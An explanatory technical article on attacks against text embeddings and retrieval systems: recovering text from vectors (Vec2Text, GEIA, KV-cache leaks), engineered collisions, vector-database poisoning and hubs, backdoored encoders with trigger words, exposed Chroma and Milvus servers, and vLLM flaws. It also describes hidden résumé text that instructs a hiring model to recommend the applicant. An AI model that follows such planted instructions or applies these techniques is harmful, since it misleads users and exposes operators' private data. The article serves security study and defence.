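# Embedding-level attacks: extraction, collision and poisoning of vector representations

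## Embeddings and the three kinds of attack on them

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model produces to represent an input such as a sentence or an image. The model is called an encoder, or embedding model. Many search engines, recommendation services and chatbots compare embeddings to find inputs with similar meanings.

Attacks on embeddings fall into three groups. In extraction, an attacker recovers private text from its vector, or builds a copy of the encoder from the vectors it returns. A collision is a pair of different inputs whose vectors are equal, or close enough for a system to treat the inputs as the same. In poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters documents, vectors or parts of a model so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. The OWASP GenAI Security Project includes "vector and embedding weaknesses" in its 2026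 list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### How a vector search works

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) write the encoder as a function φ. It takes a text x, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a vector e = φ(x) of d numbers. Each encoder has a fixed d, regardless of the text's length. Mistral's mistral-embed returns 1,024 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large return 1,536 and 3,072, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026) in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*.

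Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives the example of a cat sleeping on a sofa and a dog resting on a couch. The two sentences share almost no meaningful words, but their vectors are close together, and the vector for a sentence about a falling stock market is far from both.

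An attacker can sometimes recover a text's exact wording from its embedding. Elaasar and Lopes's attack on text-embedding-3-small vectors recovered 47.4% of a set of short health-related prompts exactly, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. A person cannot read a sentence from the 1,536 numbers in such a vector, and according to Elaasar and Lopes, many operators therefore assume that an embedding protects privacy by keeping a text's meaning and losing its wording.

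The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length one, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the numerator.

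A vector database stores embeddings along with the records they represent. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector, and the database returns the records for the k stored vectors that score highest against it (the top-k). Large databases speed this up with an index that finds the nearest vectors approximately, without scoring every one. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the index first produces a list of identifiers, and the database then fetches the records. The ranking depends only on the vectors, and nothing checks that a record is really the text that produced the vector stored with it.

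An attacker can change search results by inserting one vector, without altering the existing vectors or the encoder. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the database holds A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length one. A scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and B scores 0.6, so a search with k = 1 returns A. The attacker then inserts P = (0.96, 0.28), which also has length one. P scores 0.96 and ranks first. With k = 1, the user now gets P's record instead of A's; with k = 2, P and A are returned and B is dropped. The attack affects only some queries. For the query (0, 1), B scores 0.8, A scores 0.6 and P comes last with 0.28.

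Before the insertion, the two best scores in the example differed by 0.2. Lopez Fune calls this difference the cosine gap and argues that for random vectors it shrinks as the vectors have more dimensions, so smaller changes can reorder the results. The argument and experiments use synthetic vectors, and a trained encoder may leave wider gaps.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) passes the results of such a search to a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how current systems work. The operator splits documents into chunks, encodes each chunk and stores the vectors. A chunk is typically 100 to 1,000 tokens long, according to Lopez Fune. When a user asks a question, the system encodes it and retrieves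 the nearest chunks, and a second model, the reranker, may put them in a better order. The system then combines the chosen chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer from it. The language model receives nothing else from the collection, so anyone who controls the top-k can determine what evidence it uses.

### The vectors inside a language model

A RAG database stores one vector per chunk. A language model computes one vector, called a hidden state, for every token at each of its layers (the successive stages of its computation). A 500-token passage stored as one chunk therefore has a single vector in the database, while a language model with 32 layers computes 500 hidden states for it at each layer, or 16,000 in total.

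Language models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software that runs the model stores two further vectors for each earlier token at each layer, a key and a value, in what is called the KV cache. The keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets in the next step, and the values supply the content the model combines. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that the cache has to persist while the model writes, whereas hidden states are transient. The cache often takes up gigabytes, and operators move it between machines and save it, usually without encryption because encryption would slow the service.

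The number of vectors an attacker holds affects how they can recover the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. An attacker with the whole sequence of hidden states can therefore work out the text one token at a time, confirming each before moving to the next. A database vector represents the whole text at once, so the attacker can't use it to confirm each token along the way.

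### Anisotropy and hubs

What a cosine score means depends partly on anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into some directions of the space and leave others sparse. If vectors pointed in random directions, unrelated texts would score close to zero, typically within a few hundredths for vectors of 1,536 numbers. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders and found that GPT-2, an older language model, gives two random sentences an average cosine of 0.996. On that model, a score of 0.9 would mean that two sentences are unusually dissimilar. Ten of the 19 encoders spread their vectors well, including most of those tuned for comparing texts, but E5-Mistral's were crowded despite such tuning. The same similarity threshold can therefore be strict for one encoder and lax for another. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality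 of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that how evenly recent models spread their vectors also depends on the task.

The other feature is the hub, a stored vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Hubs arise even without an attacker. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that most points in high-dimensional spaces lie at similar distances from one another, so a point slightly nearer the average of the data can end up as the closest neighbour of many others. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, reports how strong the effect is in several sets of image embeddings. In the least affected set, the most popular 1% of points appeared among other points' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points never appeared.

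An attacker can also make a hub on purpose. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) found that crafted hubs can appear relevant to many more queries than natural ones. The vector P in the example above was not a hub, because it was the best match for one query but far from the best for the other.

### What an attacker may be able to do

Published attacks assume very different kinds of access, and a result for one kind often says nothing about another.

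An attacker who can read vectors has a copy of some or all of the stored embeddings, perhaps from a leaked database. An attacker who can query the encoder can send it inputs and get vectors back, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker with only these two abilities. Other attackers can add documents, which the operator's encoder turns into vectors.

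Writing vectors directly is a stronger ability, because the attacker chooses the numbers as well as the record and doesn't have to find a text that produces them. Attackers can sometimes do this without breaking in. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a dataset with precomputed embeddings to a public platform, where unsuspecting operators download it and load it into their databases. They also describe attacks that alter the encoder itself. By tampering with its training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor that gives any text containing a certain trigger word a vector near one the attacker has picked.

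Attackers also differ in how much they know about the encoder. An attacker with white-box access knows its weights, the numbers set in training. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) assumed white-box access in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. Keeping the encoder's name secret gives limited protection. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified the encoder from a list of candidates by looking only at which documents a search returned. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) reports that the generated answers of a RAG system can be enough to identify it.

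| Ability | Extraction | Collision | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read vectors | Supplies the vectors to turn back into text | Supplies target vectors to match | Shows where to place hubs |
| Query the encoder | Tests guesses at a text; collects examples for copying the encoder | Scores candidate inputs against a target | Tests whether a document will rank highly |
| Add documents | Not needed | Puts the colliding text where the system will compare it | Plants passages for chosen queries |
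| Write vectors directly | Not needed | Makes the search for a colliding text unnecessary | Plants hubs, or attaches a false record to a well-placed vector |
| Alter model parts | Not needed | Makes inputs with a trigger land near a chosen vector | Changes results whenever the trigger appears |

Collision and poisoning overlap in practice. According to Mu and colleagues, a poisoned passage in a RAG system must be similar enough to the target query to enter the top-k, and must then mislead the language model into giving the answer the attacker wants. A passage on the right topic with a false answer can enter the top-k without a collision, since its vector reflects what it is about, but a passage on an unrelated topic needs one.

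### Inversion and collision as one search

Embedding inversion is the reconstruction of an input from its embedding. Morris and colleagues state it as a search for the text whose vector points most nearly the same way as a given vector e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), over all texts x

There are far too many texts to try them all, so the attacker proposes one, encodes it, compares the resulting vector with e, and revises the text.

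Song and colleagues define a hostile collision in almost the same terms. Given a target text, the attacker looks for another text that is unrelated in meaning but that a model scores as highly similar. When the score is the cosine between embeddings, the two problems differ only in the requirement that the texts be unrelated, so the same tools can serve for both. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) reconstructed private text with a method from earlier work on writing documents for retrieval poisoning and other attacks. A language model proposes likely next tokens, the encoder scores each extended text against the target vector, and the search keeps the highest-scoring texts.

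Inversion succeeds only if x is the original text or close to it, while a hostile collision succeeds if x means something else. A high cosine does not show which of the two the attacker has found. When Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov inverted vectors from the GTE encoder, the search produced texts with an average cosine of 0.97 to the target but a word-overlap score of only 38 out of 100. A separate correction model, which had no access to the target vector, raised the overlap to 53 but lowered the cosine to 0.94. In the two-number example, A and B also have a high cosine, 0.96, although they stand for different documents.

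Morris and colleagues take a score of exactly 1 as proof that the attacker has the original text, because collisions "are rare and can be ignored". This assumption is sensible for exact equality, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove a related result for the hidden states of language models. But deployed systems seldom require exact equality. A semantic cache, for example, reuses an earlier answer when a new query's embedding is close enough to an old one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, give the usual rule, which counts any score at or above a set threshold as a match. They contrast this with cryptographic hash functions, which turn data into short codes and are designed so that the smallest change in the input scrambles the output. Encoders must instead give similar inputs similar embeddings, or the cache would rarely find a match. An attacker who wants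 a collision therefore only needs an input that scores at or above the threshold.

The word "collision" has a second use in this literature. In the collision attack of Luo and colleagues, the attacker holds a leaked KV cache, runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model, and compares the resulting vectors with the leaked ones. A close match is the "collision" and confirms the guess. Song, Rush and Shmatikov instead use the word for two different inputs that the system mistakes for each other. The attack on the KV cache is a form of inversion because it aims to recover the private input.

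## Where attackers gain access to embeddings

Attackers can reach embeddings by six main routes, which differ in whether they allow reading, querying or writing. Some need a security failure, and others are open to any customer or member of the public.

| Route | Read vectors | Query the encoder | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open or flawed vector database | Yes, usually with the original text | Sometimes, if the server encodes search text itself | Yes, both vectors and records |
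| Embedding API | Only vectors for the attacker's own inputs | Yes | No |
| Documents gathered from open sources | No | No | Documents only; the operator's encoder computes the vectors |
| Public dataset with ready-made vectors | Only the published vectors | No | Yes, if an operator loads the attacker's dataset |
| Serving interface that accepts embeddings | No | No | Yes, as input to the attacker's own request |
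| KV cache outside protected memory | Yes, keys and values | No | Yes, if the attacker can alter the copy before the model reloads it |

### Open vector databases

Many vector databases come with authentication turned off. According to Orca Security, a cloud security company, their makers designed them for quick experiments on a developer's own machine and expect developers to turn authentication on before putting them online. Chroma, a widely used open-source vector database, has authentication off by default. If an operator gives it a public address without turning authentication on, anyone who finds that address can read and change the records.

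UpGuard (2025), another security company, found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet in April 2025. Its researchers requested each one's list of collections (separate groups of documents) and then their contents, and 406 returned data. The other 764 gave an authentication error or held nothing. A stranger may have been able to write to some of the empty ones, so the number open to writing may be higher than 406.

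Most of the 406 held little of value and seemed to belong to people trying out the software, but about a third had five or more collections, and the largest had 4,315. Some appeared to serve live chatbots. Several held descriptions of hotels and apartments in and around India, which are harmless to publish, and one held customer-support chat logs. The most serious case leaked personal information from Canva Creators, a programme of the design company Canva.

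Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues later identified 2,500 exposed Chroma servers in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from Trend Micro's TrendAI. They used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, from the start of September to mid-December 2025. TrendAI gathered servers over three and a half months and UpGuard surveyed the internet in a single month, so the higher count doesn't mean that exposure doubled between the two surveys. In mid-2025, The Stack's *10,000 Ollama servers publicly exposed* reported a Trend Micro figure of only 200, but that figure covers Chroma servers that were "completely unprotected", not all reachable ones.

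Girnus and colleagues also sampled the documents on the servers. To avoid spreading private data, they had a language model on an isolated machine sort each document into categories and then discarded the text. The model found personal information and corporate data, but no one checked its output, and the researchers advise taking the results "with a large pinch of salt".

Other scanners have reported what they found without giving counts. *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026*, by the scanning company LeakIX, describes an open database running Qdrant, another vector database, with over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. LeakIX scans for six vector databases and similar search engines, and its database tools connect and run queries rather than only reading a version number. Orca Security found medical records, facial-recognition records and passwords in open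 databases. One database held support tickets in which customers had written their login details, and Orca's researchers used those details to log in to customer accounts on other platforms.

A count of reachable servers doesn't show how many are open or how many hold private data. In UpGuard's survey, only about one in three returned data. A count is also a poor guide to who runs the servers. Girnus and colleagues warn that many of those located in the United States may belong to operators elsewhere who rent American cloud machines. It also can't show whether anyone besides the researchers has copied or changed the data. Internet scans miss databases that only a company's staff or a shared service's customers can reach, although an attacker may be one of those people.

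An intruder in an open database usually does not need embedding inversion, because the database generally stores the original text next to the vectors, as Orca Security points out. Inversion matters when vectors leak without their text, for example when the operator keeps the documents in a separate system.

Write access is useful to an attacker even when the contents are public. UpGuard demonstrated this on Chroma by uploading misleading documents, removing correct ones and replacing others with documents that directed users to attacker-controlled resources. For example, an attacker who can edit the public information behind a hotel's chatbot, such as its opening hours, could send guests who ask for a payment page to a fraudulent one.

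### Flaws in Chroma and Milvus

Turning on authentication protects a database only if the software enforces it properly. In 2026, researchers disclosed serious failures of this kind in two vector databases. Each failure has a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw.

The more severe Chroma flaw, CVE-2026-45829, lets an attacker without an account take over the server. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, traces it to two mistakes. First, a client creating a collection can name the encoder to use, which Chroma's Python server fetches from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A model there may come with program code, and the server would run it. Second, the server loaded the model before checking whether the client had permission to create a collection, so it rejected the request only after the attacker's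 code had run. That code could reach passwords and keys for other services as well as all the data on disk, so the attacker could read and write vectors.

The flaw affects Chroma's Python server from version 1.0.0 on, but not its server written in Rust. Tonglet found that 73% of the Chroma servers visible through Shodan ran version 1.0.0 or later. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives this as the share running vulnerable versions. But Chroma's ready-made installation images have used the Rust server since version 1.0.0, so the share that an attacker could take over is probably smaller.

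It is unclear whether Chroma has fixed the flaw. HiddenLayer reported it on 17 February 2026 and tried to reach the project three more times by mid-April. It published on 18 May, when the newest version it had checked, 1.5.8, was still vulnerable. Three days later ThaiCERT noted that version 1.5.9 was out but nobody had officially confirmed a fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), updated on 29 May, lists "version 1.0.0 or later" as affected. Operators can avoid the problem by using the Rust server. Tonglet advises those who keep the Python server to let only trusted clients connect to it.

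Accounts also conflict on whether attackers have used the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* states that attackers are exploiting it and mentions more than 4,500 instances found with FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, though that figure counts servers rather than attacks. HOL's *CVE-2026-45829*, which draws on data from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says its sources do not mark the flaw as known to be exploited.

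A second flaw, CVE-2026-45830, affects Chroma servers shared by several customers, or tenants. According to HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), when a request gives a collection's unique identifier, Chroma does not check that the collection belongs to the user's tenant. Any user with an account who knows the identifier can therefore read, change or delete another tenant's data. This gives an attacker less access than taking over the server, but a scan for databases that need no login would not reveal it, because the server requires one. The entry in OSV's open database of software flaws, *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), was last modified on 28 October 2026 and still lists the flaw as present in "version 0.4.17 or later".

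Girnus and colleagues found that the most common version among exposed Chroma servers in late 2025 was 0.6.3, released that January. It is too old to have CVE-2026-45829 but falls within the range affected by the cross-tenant flaw. They also found that operators tend to install Chroma once and never update it, so a fix would reach many servers slowly or not at all.

Milvus, another open-source vector database, had a flaw, CVE-2026-26190, that attackers could exploit without an account. By default, Milvus opened a second network port for monitoring and made its full data interface available there without authentication. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26190*, anyone who could reach the port could manipulate data and manage login credentials. A debugging function on the same port relied on a predictable default token. An operator who had protected the main port could therefore still have left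 the database open to reading and writing. OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), an advisory of 11 February, rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. The developers fixed the flaw in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26190* lists the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), which means that someone has shown how an attack would work, but not that attackers have used it.

### Access through normal use

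Embedding APIs give query access to anyone with an account. This access is especially useful to an attacker who has also obtained stored vectors from the same encoder, because they can embed guessed texts and compare the results with those vectors. Chroma lets clients name the encoder in a collection's settings, so an intruder who can read those settings may learn which service to query.

In document ingestion, an operator collects documents and encodes them for search. If the collection includes material from the public, anyone can add to it without access to the database. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains instructions, in white text on a white background, telling the language model to recommend the candidate. The hiring system encodes the hidden text with the rest, and the model reads it when someone asks about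 the applicant. OWASP recommends extracting text with tools that detect hidden content and accepting data only from verified sources. The second measure is hard to apply to a system meant to receive documents from strangers.

Customers who write to a help desk can add text to a vector database, perhaps without knowing it, if the operator loads their messages into one. The support tickets that Orca Security found and the chat logs that UpGuard found got into vector databases this way. The practice can also expose private data, since a chatbot may retrieve one customer's message while answering another. UpGuard reports that LlamaIndex, a maker of AI software, leaked personal information after feeding real support tickets to its support bot.

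Li and colleagues describe public datasets that come with ready-made vectors. An attacker who supplies such a dataset has more control than one who supplies only documents, and can use it to plant hubs. An operator could replace the attacker's vectors by re-encoding the texts, but that takes the time and computing power that ready-made vectors are meant to save.

### Serving interfaces that accept embeddings

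Some software for running language models lets a caller send vectors in place of a written prompt. The best-documented case is vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models to many users. Language models first turn each token of a prompt into a vector, and vLLM's prompt-embeddings feature lets callers supply these vectors directly, though only for their own requests.

The feature has had a series of security flaws. The first, CVE-2025-62164, became public in November 2025 and involved sparse tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, and the sparse format saves space by listing only the non-zero entries and their positions. If an array has 4,000 places but only three non-zero numbers, the sender lists those three values and their positions, and the server sets aside room for 4,000 numbers and puts each value in its place. If one of the positions is 9,000 and the server doesn't check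 it, the server writes to memory outside the space it set aside.

vLLM made no such check. It relied on PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning, which by default does not check sparse tensors either. Underhill (2025), in *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, reports that a malformed embedding could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. Any user with access to the interface could send one.

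The developers' first fix only switched the feature off by default. This protected operators who didn't use prompt embeddings, but anyone who turned the feature back on was as vulnerable as before. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an advisory published on 8 January, calls the fix insufficient for this reason. Version 0.13.0 of vLLM then added the missing check. In June 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the gap left by the first fix separately as CVE-2026-56340. Its entry covers versions 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0, the same range as the January advisory.

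The next flaw, CVE-2026-55514, came from a line of vLLM's code that relied on every request containing text tokens, which a request with only embeddings lacks. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514* explains that a developer had added the line to satisfy a tool that checks code for errors and did not intend it as a runtime safeguard. With certain models that handle both images and text, including Qwen2-VL, a valid embeddings-only request stopped the whole server. All other users' requests failed, and the operator had to restart the server by hand. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw.

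CVE-2026-73557 was a fault in the check meant to catch malformed tensors. vLLM turned on PyTorch's checking before unpacking an embedding and restored the previous setting afterwards. But the setting applied to the entire program, and a server handles many requests at once. One request could therefore switch checking off while another still depended on it, letting an invalid tensor through. According to Rapid7, a security company, the fault was present from a pre-release of version 0.20.2 until it was fixed in version 0.26.0.

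These are ordinary programming errors in memory handling and validation. The damage comes from the data's format or an unexpected combination of inputs, not from the vector's direction. Attacks on the geometry of embeddings use well-formed vectors that pass all of these checks, even on a fully patched server, and succeed because of where those vectors lie relative to others.

### KV caches outside protected memory

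A KV cache is easiest to protect while it stays in the memory of the machine that computed it. Each copy that an operator moves or saves gives an attacker another place to read the cache and reconstruct the prompt. An attacker who can alter a cache before a model reloads it also has write access. The same applies to latent handoffs, in which one model passes its cache or hidden states to another instead of text.

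Public scans do not measure how often this happens. The Trend Micro figures in The Stack include 2,000 unprotected Redis servers, but Redis is a general-purpose data store, and the count does not show how many held caches or embeddings.

### Documented exposure and documented attacks

OWASP added a category for vector and embedding weaknesses to its top-ten list in the 2025 edition. The category ranked eighth that year and ranks ninth in the 2026 edition, with its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The 2025 text covers unauthorised access, leaks between tenants, embedding inversion and data poisoning. It also includes a side effect that needs no attacker, which is that a chatbot may sound less empathetic once it answers from retrieved documents. The category does not cover copying an encoder. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition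 dropped model theft from the list when it added the new category.

The 2026 ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to data on past incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti gives no separate figure for vector and embedding weaknesses. Even a high figure would not show that attacks are common, because the incidents come from public vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

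Other sources also often use "incident" to mean exposure. *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, covers hundreds of misconfigured language-model servers and vector databases that the security company Legit Security found leaking emails, financial records and API keys. The OECD counts this as an incident because private information was exposed. The entry does not describe anyone reconstructing text from vectors.

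None of these scans, advisories and incident entries documents a real attacker inverting stolen embeddings or planting vectors to change search results. The closest thing to evidence of poisoning is in the TrendAI sample, where the language model labelled a few dozen documents as prompt-injection attacks, which are texts with instructions intended to hijack a model that reads them. Girnus and colleagues say this could mean that attackers were already abusing the databases, but no person confirmed the labels. Even correct labels would show only that the databases contained hostile text, not that anyone had crafted vectors to rank highly.

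This is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. An attacker can invert stolen vectors on their own computer, where the victim has no way to notice. A poisoned record looks much like any other, and an operator who keeps no log of changes may be unable to tell who added it. The scans were designed to find open servers and could easily miss a successful attack on one.

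## Reconstructing text from a vector by querying its encoder

An attacker who has stolen vectors without their text can often recover much of the text by querying the encoder that produced them. The attacker uses the queries to collect pairs of texts and vectors, to test guesses at the text behind a stolen vector, or both. Every inversion attack that Raelijohn and colleagues surveyed needs either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts paired with vectors.

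### Early attacks

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered roughly 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. In one version of the attack, they sent 200,000 sentences from books to an encoder and trained a small network to predict a sentence's words from its vector. They then tested the network on the vectors of 100,000 other sentences. Their main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recovered words that are in the original sentence with the share of the original's words that the attack recovered.

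The attack scored 74 on ALBERT and 60 on BERT, two language models that served as encoders. When Song and Raghunathan trained the network on Wikipedia instead of books, the scores fell only to 72 and 55, so an attacker doesn't need examples that closely resemble the private texts. Knowing the weights did not help against these two models, where the best white-box method scored 62 and 50.

Li, Xu and Song (2023) point out in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that one cannot tell who likes whom from the set of words "Alice", "likes" and "Bob". Their Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA) instead produces a whole sentence. They placed the embedding where the language model GPT-2 expects the first token of a text, and trained GPT-2 to continue with the sentence that the embedding came from. After training, the model can write a sentence from a new embedding alone.

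GEIA recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities (such as people, places and organisations) in a set of chat messages, depending on the encoder. On sentences based on Wikipedia, which contain many more distinct names, it recovered only 15% to 18%. The older word-predicting methods recovered less than 3% in every case and mostly returned common words such as "the" and "to".

Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, repeated the experiments and got results for GEIA within 1% to 2% of the originals. In their tests, the older methods did better than Li, Xu and Song had reported, so GEIA's lead over them may be smaller.

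### How Vec2Text works

GEIA writes its sentence once and never checks whether that sentence has the right vector. Vec2Text, the method of Morris and colleagues, checks every attempt. As before, the goal is the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e), for the encoder φ and the stolen vector e. Vec2Text proceeds as follows:

1. A first model, the inverter, turns e into a guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its vector, ê.
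3. A second model, the corrector, takes the target vector e, the guess's vector ê, the difference e − ê and the text of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker encodes the new guess and returns to step 3, for as many rounds as the budget allows.

The difference e − ê gives the direction and distance from the guess's embedding to the target. Both models are versions of T5, a language model with about 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards. T5 takes as input a sequence of vectors, one per token, so a small extra network converts each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors of the right size. For a 32-token guess, the corrector receives 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors.

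The attacker encodes a large collection of public texts and trains the inverter to reproduce each text from its vector. The attacker then runs the inverter over the same collection and trains the corrector to turn each faulty guess into the original. Morris and colleagues used five million Wikipedia passages for the open encoder GTR, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors (GPUs). Encoding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

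One of their examples is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the name right but gave the date as 11 August 1974 and the town as Erlangen, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess corrected the year but gave the date as 18 August and the town as "Egeland", and its cosine similarity was 0.99. The third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

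The attacker can also refine several guesses at once, a technique called beam search. With a beam width of 8, the corrector proposes eight new versions of each of the eight current guesses, and the attacker keeps the eight of these 64 whose vectors are closest to the target.

In the 2023 results, beam search more than doubled the rate of exact recovery from GTR vectors of 32-token Wikipedia passages. The inverter alone recovered no passages exactly, fifty rounds of correction on a single guess recovered 40.6%, and fifty rounds with beam search recovered 92.0%. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an older commercial encoder, the full search recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages.

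Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that did not receive the vectors of its guesses. After fifty rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, while the normal corrector recovered 52.0%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. Twenty rounds of correction recovered 50.0% of the texts when the search started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. Most of the exact recoveries therefore depended on querying the encoder during the attack, so an attacker who loses access to it after collecting training examples would do much worse.

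### What the 2025 reproduction confirmed

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) retested Vec2Text using the models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR vectors, compared with 92.0% originally. For passages averaging 81 tokens, they recovered 8.1% from ada-002 vectors, compared with 8.0% in 2023. Because they trained no models of their own, they confirmed how well the released models work, but not that someone else could train equally good ones.

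They could not confirm the 60.9% result because the model behind it was never public. They instead used the released model for texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token passages. They conclude that the models work best on texts close to the length used in training.

Length alone cannot explain the failure, however, because the same 128-token model achieved an F1 of 98.5 on Quora questions, which average only 16 tokens. The model may have failed on passages truncated to 32 tokens because they often break off mid-sentence, whereas Quora questions are complete texts. Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for the failure.

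On other kinds of text, Seputis and colleagues often got weaker results than Morris and colleagues had reported. They used BLEU, which compares short sequences of words and runs from 0 to 100. The score was 8.6 on biomedical texts, compared with 22.8 originally, and 57.7 on a collection of short news items and tweets, compared with 80.7. On web passages it was nearly the same, 58.1 compared with 59.6. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original work used several versions of the model, and they found that some of its tests had as few as 90 samples.

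They also tried the attack on 3,000 real passwords leaked from a web-hosting company in 2015. They embedded each password by itself. From ada-002 vectors, the attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, but it recovered none from GTR vectors. Passwords seldom form meaningful sentences, so the ada-002 vectors must have preserved some of the spelling as well as the meaning. Recovering a password from a longer document would be a different test, because the vector would also have to represent the surrounding text.

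### Commercial encoders in November 2026

Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text models for two current commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR as a comparison. They trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. They tested the models on five categories of English text, with 800 samples per category. Each sample was between 60 and 80 characters long, about the length of one short sentence.

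The general instructions were requests that people might give a chatbot. The health-related ones came from the same collection but contained words such as "disease" or "patient". A language model reworded each general instruction to produce the paraphrased ones. The other two categories were sentences from Wikipedia and snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL code. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

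| Category | GTR | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related instructions may have been easy to reconstruct because they were repetitive. Many such prompts begin with phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without much help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test their models with no vector or with the wrong one, so they cannot tell how much the models recovered from the vector and how much they would have guessed without it. They also stress that the prompts are not medical records.

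Code was the hardest type of text to reconstruct for all three encoders. An error that would leave an English sentence readable can stop a program from running. In one published example, a one-line function that adds two numbers was reconstructed from its text-embedding-3-small vector with different variable names and an invalid final expression.

Training the two models for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs, or roughly 308 GPU-hours. Training for all three encoders took about 773 GPU-hours. Elaasar and Lopes do not give the cost of the API queries. The models only need to be trained once per encoder, so an attacker who trains them for a popular encoder can reuse them on vectors stolen from any of its customers. The attack itself took about 55 minutes for 800 vectors on one GPU, or about four seconds per vector.

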